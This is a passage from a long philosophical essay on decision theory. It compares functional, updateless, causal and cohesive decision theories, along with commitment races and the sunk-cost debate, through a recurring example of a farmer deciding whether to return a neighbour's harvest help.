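She also has to identify which part of her thinking the driver's forecast depends on. The driver doesn't know about her sore knee or the song in her head, so the forecast couldn't track a choice that depended on them. It can depend only on the part of her thinking that the driver has picked up on, perhaps something as simple as "she saved my life, so I pay."

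### Why act as if you had bound yourself?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment. Everyone agrees, they say, that if you could bind yourself in the desert to pay later, it would be rational to do so. They think it should then be rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. Binding yourself takes foresight, which you may lack, and often money. A functional decision theorist does what she would have bound herself to do, without having to bind herself first.

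Parfit would refuse this step, since he thinks it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory should endorse its own use. A causal decision theorist would, if she could, make herself stop following CDT in future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept this and say that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve "rational" for ways of deciding that you wouldn't want to give up.

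Their argument from the value of information relies on a principle from economics, that a fully rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential decision theorist whose neighbour predicts her correctly 95% of the time can expect 85 if she has to decide before finding out whether she has been helped, because she will then work. If she finds out first, she can expect only 5, because she will leave and her neighbour will probably foresee this. She would therefore pay up to 80 in advance for a blindfold, as long as her neighbour knew she was wearing it. A functional decision theorist does not need a blindfold, because she returns the help whether or not she can see.

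The principle is good when you are learning about the weather, but less secure when other people react to what you know. A hostage may be glad not to have seen the kidnapper's face, and there is nothing wrong with that reasoning. An evidential decision theorist could say the same about the blindfold.

Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments get their force from a simpler one, that people who follow FDT get more of what they want. They ask you to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she came to believe the correct theory and did worse as a result. They call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes you for your way of deciding, and fair if it does so for predictions about what you will do. The driver's problem is fair, because he doesn't care how you arrive at paying, as long as you pay. Parfit's demon is unfair, because it rewards people for thinking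 that they must be called Bertie. This distinction is their reply to the objection the demon seems to raise, that a reward for holding a theory doesn't make it true.

That is a reasonable distinction, and it covers your neighbour, who only wants the field cleared. But it doesn't settle which theory does best in fair problems, because the theories measure success differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares CDT and EDT with a third rival and finds that, without further assumptions, we can't tell which benefits its followers most. One reason is that following a theory may have effects beyond those of the acts it leads to.

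### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, wrote code in which FDT competes against other theories. His version of the prisoner's dilemma shows where FDT could gain an advantage. Two players get 7 each if they both cooperate and 4 each if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1.

Two CDT agents defect and get 4 each, even if they are exact copies and know it. Two FDT agents who know they share a decision function cooperate and get 7 each. An FDT agent who meets a CDT agent shares no decision function with it, so it defects too, and both get 4. If half of a population follows each theory and pairs form at random, the FDT agents will average 5.5 and the CDT agents 4. FDT should therefore spread if success leads to more offspring.

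This resembles Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who do well by recognising one another. It depends on agents knowing which theory their partner follows, and Topper assumes they do. He suggests this could be realistic for AI systems, since they are easy to copy, but it is less realistic for farmers.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that evolution would probably favour creatures who cooperate in such cases, but he doubts that it would have to give them FDT. Evolution could instead change what they want. If a prisoner cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, a causal decision theorist will advise her to stay silent. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. People seem to be more like this than like Topper's agents. But the calculation that left you 10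 worse off already included how much you care about your neighbour, so a farmer built to Schwarz's design would still leave if she cared slightly too little.

### "Not on the table"

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but few philosophers have adopted it. Schwarz wrote his criticisms as a referee for a different paper on FDT, which was rejected. In 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that no academic decision theorists accept FDT, not even Levinstein. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply from the same year, is by someone who claims to be the exception.

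Schwarz's main complaint is that FDT doesn't account for the situation you are already in. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. On FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." You could argue in the same way that a farmer whose corn is already in the barn has no reason to work to avoid going without help, because she has already been helped.

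He admits that he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept. The claim that FDT does better doesn't settle it either. Suppose a hundred farmers follow FDT and a hundred follow CDT, and their neighbours are right 95% of the time. About 95 of the first group get help and end up with 90 each, or 8,550 in all. About five of the second group get help and end up with 100 each, or 500 in all. The FDT group does far better overall, but each member who got help would have ended up with 10 more by leaving. Schwarz thinks it is somewhat better to compare people facing the same problem, however they came to face it. In that comparison, selfish followers of CDT generally do better.

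Artifax, a commenter on Schwarz's post, answers that the situations in which FDT loses can't arise if the predictor is perfect. An infallible blackmailer won't approach someone who would refuse, and an infallible neighbour won't help someone who would leave, so it is contradictory to imagine keeping both the help and your 10. Schwarz replies that he meant his predictors to be only very reliable, which makes the situations possible. Real neighbours are fallible, and some people have taken the help and left.

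The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same complaint with a different case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Right costs you $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying so. You are the last person in the universe. On FDT you should take Left, because if your function outputs "Left", there is almost certainly no bomb and you save $100.

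MacAskill says this breaks a principle any theory should respect: if you know exactly what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you most. Clearing your neighbour's field breaks it too, since you know you will have 90 if you stay and 100 if you leave. The researcher Abram Demski replies that a decision problem should come with an account of how people come to face it, and that we should judge their choices by how they fare across all the possibilities in that account. By that standard, taking Left does well, because someone who takes it nearly always saves $100 and almost never burns.

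Bentham's Bulldog describes a case closer to trust, because the benefit comes first. Everyone in the world falls asleep. A predictor wakes you only if he forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake up and live happily for thirty years, and according to FDT you should then cut off your leg.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied by recommending the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's discussion of a prisoner's dilemma between perfect deterministic twins as good evidence that something is wrong with CDT. It may well be, but a twin usually chooses without knowing what the other has done, and an evidential decision theorist cooperates there too. The case isn't a reason to ignore a benefit you can already see.

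The leg case also shows how little FDT has to do with trust as Baier or Jones understands it. Leaving without clearing the field makes your neighbour 10 worse off, while keeping your leg makes nobody worse off. Most people will feel that this difference is important, but it affects FDT's calculation only so far as you care about your neighbour. The rest of the calculation depends on the forecast.

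### Imagining that the function came out differently

If your decision function outputs "return the help" in a given situation, that output is a mathematical fact. To evaluate leaving instead, you have to suppose that the function outputs something else, which is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians make impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. But they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and they say that working out what depends on what in such cases is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They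 are encouraged that people reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true.

They also accuse causal decision theorists of imagining impossible things. They say that considering taking one box while holding the prediction fixed means imagining your body doing one thing while your decision function outputs another. Schwarz disputes this description. When he imagines taking one box, he imagines a world in which his decision function outputs one-boxing and the predictor got it wrong, which could easily happen.

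A commenter on LessWrong suggests a way to avoid supposing anything you know to be false. Imagine that you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. While you are still deciding, you don't know what your function outputs. You can assume that it outputs "cooperate", trace the steps that led there, and check whether the same steps would work with "red" and "blue" swapped throughout. If they would, your twin cooperates too. This is a good answer for twins, but a neighbour's thinking is so unlike yours that swapping a few words couldn't turn a record of one into a record of the other.

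In Schwarz's example of Procreation, you are wondering whether to have children, and you know that it would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So on FDT you should have children and be miserable for the sake of an existence you already have, even though nobody predicted your choice or relied on you. Artifax objects that your grandfather must have reasoned in the same way, and so on back to an ancestor whose own father had not, and who would therefore have had no children. Schwarz answers that the link between the generations only has to be likely.

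Schwarz suggests supposing something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who leaves." Such people exist, so the supposition doesn't contradict any mathematics, and your father's choice needn't change with yours. But this would bring FDT very close to Gauthier's view in *Morals by Agreement*, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the resemblance.

### What does your neighbour's gut feeling compute?

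MacAskill raises a different difficulty about functions, using the example of an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then outputs its negative. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators are doing the same thing. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical objects, and no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run yours, and FDT doesn't tell you what to do.

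*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* responds by giving up the search for such a fact and counting the two calculators as a match because their outputs agree once relabelled. On this version of the theory, you start with what CDT recommends, then look for processes elsewhere in the world that match your own way of deciding, using the methods a programmer might use to check whether two programs do the same job. You depart from CDT only if you find a match that you can confirm and gain from. MacAskill had worried that your brain might match part of the US economy under some relabelling. The paper replies that nobody has found such a match, let alone one that anyone could use.

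Functional decision theory works well for calculators and simulations, but your neighbour probably came over with their tools because they had a feeling that you were all right, not because they had simulated you.

You can interpret that feeling in at least two ways. Perhaps years of watching you have given your neighbour a rough model of how you decide, which predicts that if they help you, you will help them. Then the forecast depends on your decision function, and on FDT you should clear the field. Or perhaps your neighbour is responding to your voice, your handshake and your likeness to your grandmother, and would feel the same about anyone with those features. Then the feeling is like Susan's lesion, and on FDT you should leave. Your neighbour couldn't tell you which it was. MacAskill thinks that most forecasts people make are of the second kind, and imagines a predictor who knows only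 that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He also finds it hard to believe that a slight increase in the forecaster's sophistication could, at some exact point, reverse what you should do.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the answer flips, and considers a shrewd human predictor who goes by instinct. Such a person's forecast is connected to your decision, but only to a limited extent. Ideally, you would convey that you will one-box if they are sharp enough to see that you will, and two-box otherwise. People who know each other well can sometimes manage this. Usually, according to the post, you take both boxes and the predictor sees it coming, which in the harvest case means that your neighbour stays at home.

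You could instead treat the question probabilistically. Let *p* be the probability that your neighbour's feeling depends on what your function outputs here, and suppose that if it doesn't, they would have helped you anyway. Returning the help is worth 90 either way. Leaving is worth 0 if the feeling depends on your function and 100 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*). Returning the help is therefore better if *p* is more than one tenth. Critch's argument gives the same threshold, but here you can be sure that you are the real farmer, and your uncertainty is about whether your neighbour's feeling depends on your function.

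MacAskill could answer that you can't assign a probability if there is no fact for it to be about. Even if there is a fact, a question from Schwarz makes *p* hard to estimate. If your function had output "leave" in this last harvest, would it also have output "leave" in the earlier ones, when you were staying on the farm and would want help again the next year? If so, your neighbour would have known you as a cheat and stayed at home. If not, they would have watched you return the same thirty years of favours and thought just as well of you.

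## What is gained and lost by ignoring the news that one has been trusted?

Before your neighbour comes over, you might think it unlikely that they would help just anyone. Once they have cleared your field, you can reason that you intend to leave, and a neighbour who knew that would have stayed at home, so this one must help everybody. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you can't use the news that way. You score each policy open to you by your starting beliefs, and then follow the best one in the situation you are in.

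The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) as a design for a program that has to choose its outputs. Such a program can consider every process that calls it, including any predictor's model of it, and pick the output that makes those processes run as it prefers.

Suppose your neighbour is one of two kinds of person. With probability *x* they help everyone. Otherwise they read you perfectly, and help only if you would return the help. You may find yourself helped or not helped, and you can work in their field or not in either case, so you have four policies:

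| If helped | If not helped | Neighbour reads you | Neighbour helps everyone | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Don't work | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Work | Work | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Don't work | Don't work | 0 | 100 | 100*x* |
| Don't work | Work | −10 | 100 | 110*x* − 10 |

The top two tie only because a farmer who returns help always gets it here. If there were any chance that the neighbour helps nobody, that would count against working unhelped. So the choice is between 90 and 100*x*, and on UDT you should clear the field unless *x* is above 0.9.

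Causal and evidential decision theorists treat the help as settled, so they leave even if *x* was only 0.2 that morning. At that value they can expect 20 from a neighbour, while a follower of UDT can expect 90. A causal decision theorist could also stick to the better policy if she thought she might be an exact copy in the forecaster's head. When *x* is above 0.9, followers of all three theories leave, because so many neighbours help everyone that being trustworthy is no longer the better policy.

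Under UDT, it is still hard to work out what depends on your decision. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls the problem open. Someone who doubts that your neighbour's gut feeling depends on your decision will have the same doubts about *x*.

### What an updateless farmer can learn

An updateless policy is still a rule for responding to what you observe, though the name suggests a refusal to learn. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn, a program must output the probability that it will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to output the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball the program outputs 4/9. The program never revises its beliefs in a separate step, but it gives the same answers as someone who does.

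In the urn example, what you say after seeing a red ball doesn't affect whether a red ball is drawn. More generally, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), UDT has you act as if you had updated whenever your choice in one situation makes almost no difference to how likely the other situations are or how well they go. If you hear that the price of corn has risen, you can just sell. The news that your neighbour has helped you is different, because how you would respond to help affects whether your neighbour gives it.

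### From single acts to whole policies

Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, doesn't compare whole policies. It compares the acts available in the situation you are in, but scores them by your starting beliefs. Let *o* be what you have observed, *u* the value of the outcome to you, and π\* the policy you in fact follow. Using starting beliefs throughout, the two versions are:

- UDT 1.0: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)
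- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E(*u* | π\* = π), then do π(*o*)

As in functional decision theory, *o* only picks out which of your responses you are considering.

Demski and colleagues use an experiment to show why Dai changed the theory. You press a red button or a green one. The experimenter then erases your memory of it, tells you this is your second turn, and asks you to press again. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose you assign probability *r* to pressing red on the other turn. Pressing red is then worth 5*r* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*), so under UDT 1.0 you press red if *r* is above two thirds. If you think the same way on both turns, you get $5.

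Under UDT 1.1 you compare complete plans and press green twice. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets this out as an algorithm that scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at the actual input. It then looks up the answer without needing to calculate another expected value.

A farmer can fall into the same trap. Suppose your neighbour will help you only if you would return the help on both wet and dry days. If you are sure you would leave on a wet day, UDT 1.0 gives you no reason to stay on a dry one, since your neighbour won't help you either way. To see that you could get the help, you have to consider changing both answers together.

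### Cohesive decision theory

A close relative of UDT appears in academic philosophy, where its inventor proposed it mainly as a counterexample. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads people to disaster. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9.

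Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory, since she would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so how well she would do there doesn't defend the advice the original Eve gets.

It would be a defence if every theory failed her, so Meacham constructs one that doesn't. Cohesive decision theory has you do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. You score a complete strategy *S* by adding up, over all the ways the world might be, how likely each one is given *S* multiplied by how good it is:

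- Value of *S* = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* is a way the world might be, and *ic* and *iu* are your *initial* credences and values. The theory comes in causal and evidential versions, depending on how you read "given *S*".

Unlike a resolute chooser, you don't need to have made a plan, or to have much willpower. A farmer who gave no thought to returning the help until her corn was in the barn can still ask what she would have bound herself to do. The theory therefore applies more widely than Gauthier's, which starts from an assurance that somebody gave.

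Meacham admits that the theory has some odd results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere in her local bar but expects that she will drink if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. By the same reasoning, a farmer who expects that she will fail to return her neighbour's help should still tell the neighbour that she will return it, since the best strategy is to say so and then do it. The neighbour would be better off if the farmer paid more attention to what she was likely to do.

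People have asked Meacham why it would be reasonable to act on initial beliefs instead of current ones. He answers that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever standard decision theory recommends. That seems fair, but he has no neutral argument for his own side either. He thinks we should believe a theory because its verdicts are intuitively correct, and people's intuitions about a farmer with a full barn differ.

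### Paying for help that never came

In the harvest case you at least received something. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which you receive nothing. Omega, who predicts perfectly and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You first hear about this after the toss, so you had no chance to commit yourself, and paying now gains you nothing.

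Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. So under updateless decision theory (UDT), you should hand over the $100.

Suppose you farm one side of a valley, and hail destroys the crop of a stranger who farms the other. She asks for help that would leave you 10 worse off and tells you, truthfully, that if the hail had fallen on your side she would have given you help worth 100, provided she judged that you would have done the same for her. If she is an excellent judge and the hail was equally likely to fall on either side, a policy of helping was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. So on UDT you should help her, although she has never trusted you with anything or given you anything. UDT supports keeping faith only as part of a much larger class of acts that would have been worth committing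 to.

This breadth makes risky exchanges possible. Gauthier's test releases a farmer from her word if such an exchange turns out badly for her, so nobody will make one with her. On UDT she returns the help even when she is unlucky, because in Gauthier's example that policy had an expected value of 6.4 beforehand, against 5 for staying out of the exchange. She can therefore promise sincerely to return it. For the same reason, a builder who hits rock finishes the job at the price he quoted.

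But the unlucky farmer reasons exactly like someone who pays Omega. Both accept a loss because of how well they would have done with better luck. If you find it absurd to pay Omega, you can still admire the builder, but you need another reason, and the obvious one is that he gave his word.

A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make the case more natural. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets, and only two are left, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Two people replied that you do. Others pointed out that you want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do such favours again, but Nesov had excluded future benefits like these. Bob also lost $100 trying to do you a favour, whereas Omega has lost nothing. Making the example more like ordinary trust therefore makes it a worse test of whether counterfactual gains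 alone are a reason to pay.

### Which starting beliefs?

The natural starting point in the harvest case is the morning when your neighbour was deciding. You actually held beliefs then, and you can remember them. In counterfactual mugging there was never a time when you knew the rules of the game but not how the coin had landed, so you have to imagine someone in that position and ask what she would have wanted.

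Another commenter on the post shows how much this matters by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. Suppose you are about to meet one of them, and the probability that it is No-mega is *p*. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so refusing is better if *p* is above about a third. If you ignore No-mega because Omega is the one standing in front of you, you are updating on Omega's arrival but not on the coin, and you need a reason to treat the two differently.

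Meacham considers several ways to choose the starting beliefs. They could be the first ones you ever had, but it seems arbitrary to bind an adult to the opinions of a small child. They could also be the beliefs you ought to have if you had no evidence, or those of an ideal person in your situation. He prefers the second to the first, but philosophers disagree about whether only one set of beliefs is reasonable without evidence. If more than one is, two farmers with the same thirty years of experience might start from different values of *x*, and one would clear the field while the other drove away.

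Demski and colleagues worry about this for anyone who needs time to think. Your earliest beliefs, before you had worked anything out, may have been close to arbitrary, and it is doubtful that you should do what they would have recommended. Demski and colleagues look for a way to address the problem in a variant of Nesov's game. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails, and the coin has an unknown bias. Omega tosses the coin several times in front of you before the toss that counts.

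If Omega predicts what you would do *after seeing those particular tosses*, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair. So you can use whatever news the predictor took into account. If your neighbour already knew that the ground was wet when they decided to help, they were predicting what you would do on wet ground, and you can base your calculation on wet ground alone. If it rained after they decided, you have to use a policy that covers both wet and dry ground.

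A different problem arises when you learn of a possibility you had never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that you should then revise your starting beliefs to include it and reconsider your policy. Suppose you discover, after your neighbour has helped you, that some people help everyone as a religious duty. You ask what probability you would have given that morning to your neighbour being one of them, if you had thought of it. You don't set it at 1 on the grounds that you were planning to leave and got help anyway. If the answer is 0.3, leaving was worth 30 and you should still clear the field.

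A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because you are doing what would have been best by the beliefs you should have started with. This is a sensible reply, but it relies on you to judge honestly what you would have thought, even though a convenient answer would save you a day's work.

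### Racing to commit

Starting beliefs can also do damage when two people act on them. Suppose you and your neighbour would both gain from exchanging help but haven't settled the terms. You could each give a day, or one of you could hold out for two days in return for one. If you wait to hear your neighbour's demand and accept anything better than nothing, they will gain most by demanding two days, so you would do better to be someone who never gives in.

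If you start out fairly confident that your neighbour will back down, your best policy may be to insist on two days whatever they say. But if your neighbour is equally confident about you and does the same, both crops rot, even though each of you followed the policy that looked best at the start. If one of you had given in on learning that the other wouldn't, that person would have got a poor bargain, but both crops would have been saved.

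Thinking too carefully about your neighbour may even seem dangerous. If you conclude that they are stubborn, you have a reason to yield, and if they can foresee this, they have a reason to be stubborn. So each of you is tempted to commit early, when you know least, in what researchers call a commitment race.

Defenders of UDT reply that someone who follows it can learn anything she likes, because she responds to each piece of news as her earlier self would have wanted. She would have a reason to stay ignorant only if someone were willing to make themselves worse off to punish her for knowing things. On their view, information harms people who update, such as the evidential decision theorist who would pay for a blindfold, and following UDT prevents that harm.

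That is right about what UDT means, but it doesn't solve the problem. You still have to settle in advance which news your acts will depend on. If they depend on what your neighbour demands, you can avoid disaster, but your neighbour can exploit you. Ignoring the demands prevents exploitation, but you may then both refuse to give way. Which is better depends on what your neighbour is like, and you have only your starting beliefs to judge that by. You can't learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because your choice would then depend on what you had learned.

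Commitment races are most dangerous while people are bargaining over terms. By the time your corn is in the barn, you and your neighbour have an understanding that is better for both of you than no exchange, and clearing the field is not a way to hold out for more. So commitment races are a reason to doubt UDT as a complete theory of rational choice, but only a weak reason not to clear this field.

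### Ignoring only some of the news

You can also be partly updateless, taking only some kinds of news into account when you score your policies. One proposal is to update on what you calculate but not on what you observe. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks you for $100 if the digit is even. If it is even, the case in which Omega would have paid you is mathematically impossible, rather than merely one that failed to happen. Under the proposal, you refuse to pay once you have worked out the digit. You miss some deals that would have looked good beforehand, but you never have a reason to avoid thinking, which somewhat reduces the pressure in commitment races.

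A more tempting compromise for a trustee is to ignore only the news that someone has trusted you. You would still take account of how the coin landed and where the hail fell, so you would refuse both Omega and the woman across the valley. But when deciding whether to clear your neighbour's field, you would still compare 90 with 100*x*, and you would clear it.

This brings back Gauthier's problem, though it seems to keep only the attractive part of UDT. Suppose the farmer with the risky exchange has been unlucky, and takes that into account. If she is someone who returns help even then, her neighbour helps and she ends up with 0. If she isn't, her neighbour foresees it and stays at home, and she has 5. She therefore chooses to break her word when she is unlucky, so nobody will make the exchange with her. To get the 6.4, she has to ignore her bad luck as well as the help, and then she has no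 principled reason to refuse Omega.

### Relying on your later self

A policy is useful only if you will still follow it when the time comes, which is why a causal decision theorist would pay for a device that forces her to return the help. Demski and colleagues treat this as a matter of trust between a person's earlier self, the trustor, and her later self, the trustee. The earlier self trusts the later one if, given the chance, she wouldn't prefer to modify it. They mainly have self-modifying AI systems in mind, but they also treat this kind of trust as a test of whether a way of deciding is rational.

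They prove that someone who follows UDT 1.1 passes as long as the problem is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. For any plan that uses a device, another plan leads to the same behaviour without one. In a fair problem the two plans are equally good, so she never strictly prefers the device.

A neighbour who can inspect devices but can't judge character isn't fair in this sense, because they would help a farmer with a visible device and refuse one who has no device but would behave the same way. An updateless farmer would then pay up to 90 for the device, like anyone else. This is why contracts and deposits are worth having even among people who would keep their word.

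Demski and colleagues find their own proof unsatisfying, because one calculation fixes the whole plan and the earlier self never really has to rely on anyone. Real people can't work out every response in advance. They trust their later selves, as they trust other people, without knowing exactly what those selves will do. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since the agent makes each choice when she comes to it. But she may want to modify herself if her choices are badly coordinated, as with the two buttons. A simple proof for UDT 1.0 assumes that such failures don't happen, and Demski and colleagues complain that the agent then trusts herself only because she believes her decisions are good.

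Their most ambitious theorem requires her to know only that her later self will follow UDT 1.0, not what it will choose. It lets her change only one response at a time. It also assumes she can estimate how good the later choice will be as accurately as if she knew what it was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Even without these restrictions, the theorems would show only that an updateless farmer's morning self does not want to change her evening self. Parfit could accept that, since it is the evening self, with her own corn in the barn, who has to give up 10.

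### Loyalty to your past self

A recent proposal accepts this and stops calling the sacrifice rational. It keeps ordinary decision theory, on which you would do better to leave than to clear your neighbour's field. But everyone agrees that it can help to commit yourself in advance. The proposal is therefore that you resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to, including in situations you haven't thought of. You would then clear the field because of something like loyalty to your past self. The theory of which policies are best becomes a theory of what this commitment requires.

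You would act much like a follower of functional or updateless decision theory, without having to claim that you can influence a forecast made yesterday. The proposal also describes fairly well what keeping their word is like for many people. They feel tempted to leave and don't persuade themselves that staying is better for them, but they think of leaving as something they don't do.

However, the resolution benefits you only if you make it before your neighbour decides. If you first hear of the idea when your corn is already in the barn, adopting it today will lose you 10, and any gain would have to come from future dealings, which the harvest case excludes. You may also be unable to make a resolution that will hold. And if you made it years ago and break it now, you leave your neighbour with corn still in the field, but it isn't obvious that your disloyalty to your past self wrongs anyone,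 since that self already has everything the resolution was meant to secure.

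## Does having been reliable so far give a reason to keep faith now?

A trustworthy farmer who thinks of leaving may have thirty years of returned favours behind her as well as an old resolution. Many people would feel that this record gives her some reason to keep faith, even when nobody will ever compare it with what she does next.

Suppose you have made fifty promises to a friend and kept every one. He spent two decades recording the birds on a stretch of coast. When he knew he was dying, he offered you his boat, and in return you promised to type up his notebooks and send them to the county museum. He has since died, and nobody else heard the promise or knows that the notebooks exist. The boat is worth 100 to you. Typing the notebooks will leave you 10 worse off, counting all the effects you care about, including an easier conscience.

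### The sunk cost objection

A sunk cost is one that you have already paid and can't get back. According to the economists' doctrine, as Steele (1996) states it, you should weigh only the costs you can still avoid, and those all lie in the future. Applied to your friend's notebooks, the argument goes like this:

1. Whatever you do now, you will have kept the first fifty promises, and your friend will have trusted you and given you the boat.
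2. A fact about the past can favour one option only if the options differ in some way that involves it.
3. Typing and not typing don't differ in any such way.
4. So neither your record nor your friend's trust is a reason to type.

You can still use the past as information. Someone wondering whether to become a doctor can sensibly consider how far she has already got, because that helps her judge whether she will finish. In the same way, your record may be evidence that you would finish the typing if you started, but it doesn't give you a reason to want to.

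Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives a test for whether past costs are influencing your choice. You honour sunk costs if you choose one option but would have chosen the other had you not incurred them, with everything else the same. If you would still do the typing were this your first promise to your friend, the other fifty promises aren't your reason for doing it. If you would do it only because of them, the sunk-cost objection applies to you.

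Critch replies in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* that keeping faith only looks like a sunk cost mistake, because you can't be sure you already have the boat. Your friend may have pictured you alone with the notebooks after his funeral, and you may be making your decision in that picture, before he has given you the boat. The argument depends on his having considered what you would do later. If he gave you the boat on impulse, you have still kept the same fifty promises and he trusted you just as much, but Critch's argument gives you no reason to type, because it never treats the past itself as a reason.

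Brian Weatherson's post *Sunk Costs* (2004) distinguishes choosing a course of action at the start and sticking to it from reaching a later stage and appealing to what you have already spent. He thought many philosophers who recommend the first would not recommend the second. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Matt Weiner asked whether many arguments for one-boxing would also be arguments for honouring sunk costs. Weatherson's distinction suggests they needn't be. McClennen's resolute chooser, for example, types up the notebooks because that was the plan, and would do so even if she had never kept a promise before.

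### Acting for the sake of the past

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a more direct appeal to the past in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). He thinks that what you do now can affect the significance of something that has already happened. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he points out that you can sometimes finish a valuable project that other people worked on and can no longer complete, and so redeem efforts that would otherwise have been in vain. Your friend spent twenty years counting birds, and whether anyone benefits from that work now depends on you.

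The blog post *sunk cost fallacy* (2020) explains how Kelly distinguishes redeeming past efforts from using the past to predict the future. Even if you knew exactly how each of your options would turn out, so that the past could teach you nothing about the future, you would still need to know about the past to tell which option would redeem someone's efforts.

Kelly then presents his opponents with a dilemma. On a wide definition, you honour sunk costs whenever you are more inclined to continue something because you have invested in it. This includes continuing in order to redeem people's past efforts, which can be reasonable, so honouring sunk costs isn't always irrational. A narrower definition leaves out anyone who has an independent preference for finishing what has been started, but it also excludes some of the standard examples, such as the argument that the United States should stay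 in Vietnam so that its soldiers would not have died in vain.

He says little about why anyone should want to redeem past efforts, beyond the claim that no preference is irrational in itself. Weatherson wanted a fuller account of which past acts deserve to be redeemed. His example was the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark on a $5 million salary long after it was clear that he couldn't hit. Playing him did nothing to redeem the decision to sign him.

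Redemption is a good reason to type up the notebooks if you care about your friend's work, but the loss of 10 already includes that. It can also conflict with keeping faith. If you had promised to burn the notebooks, redeeming his twenty years of work would mean breaking your promise and sending them to the museum. Your fifty earlier promises don't need redeeming. If you drove him to the airport as promised, for example, he caught his plane regardless of what you do now.

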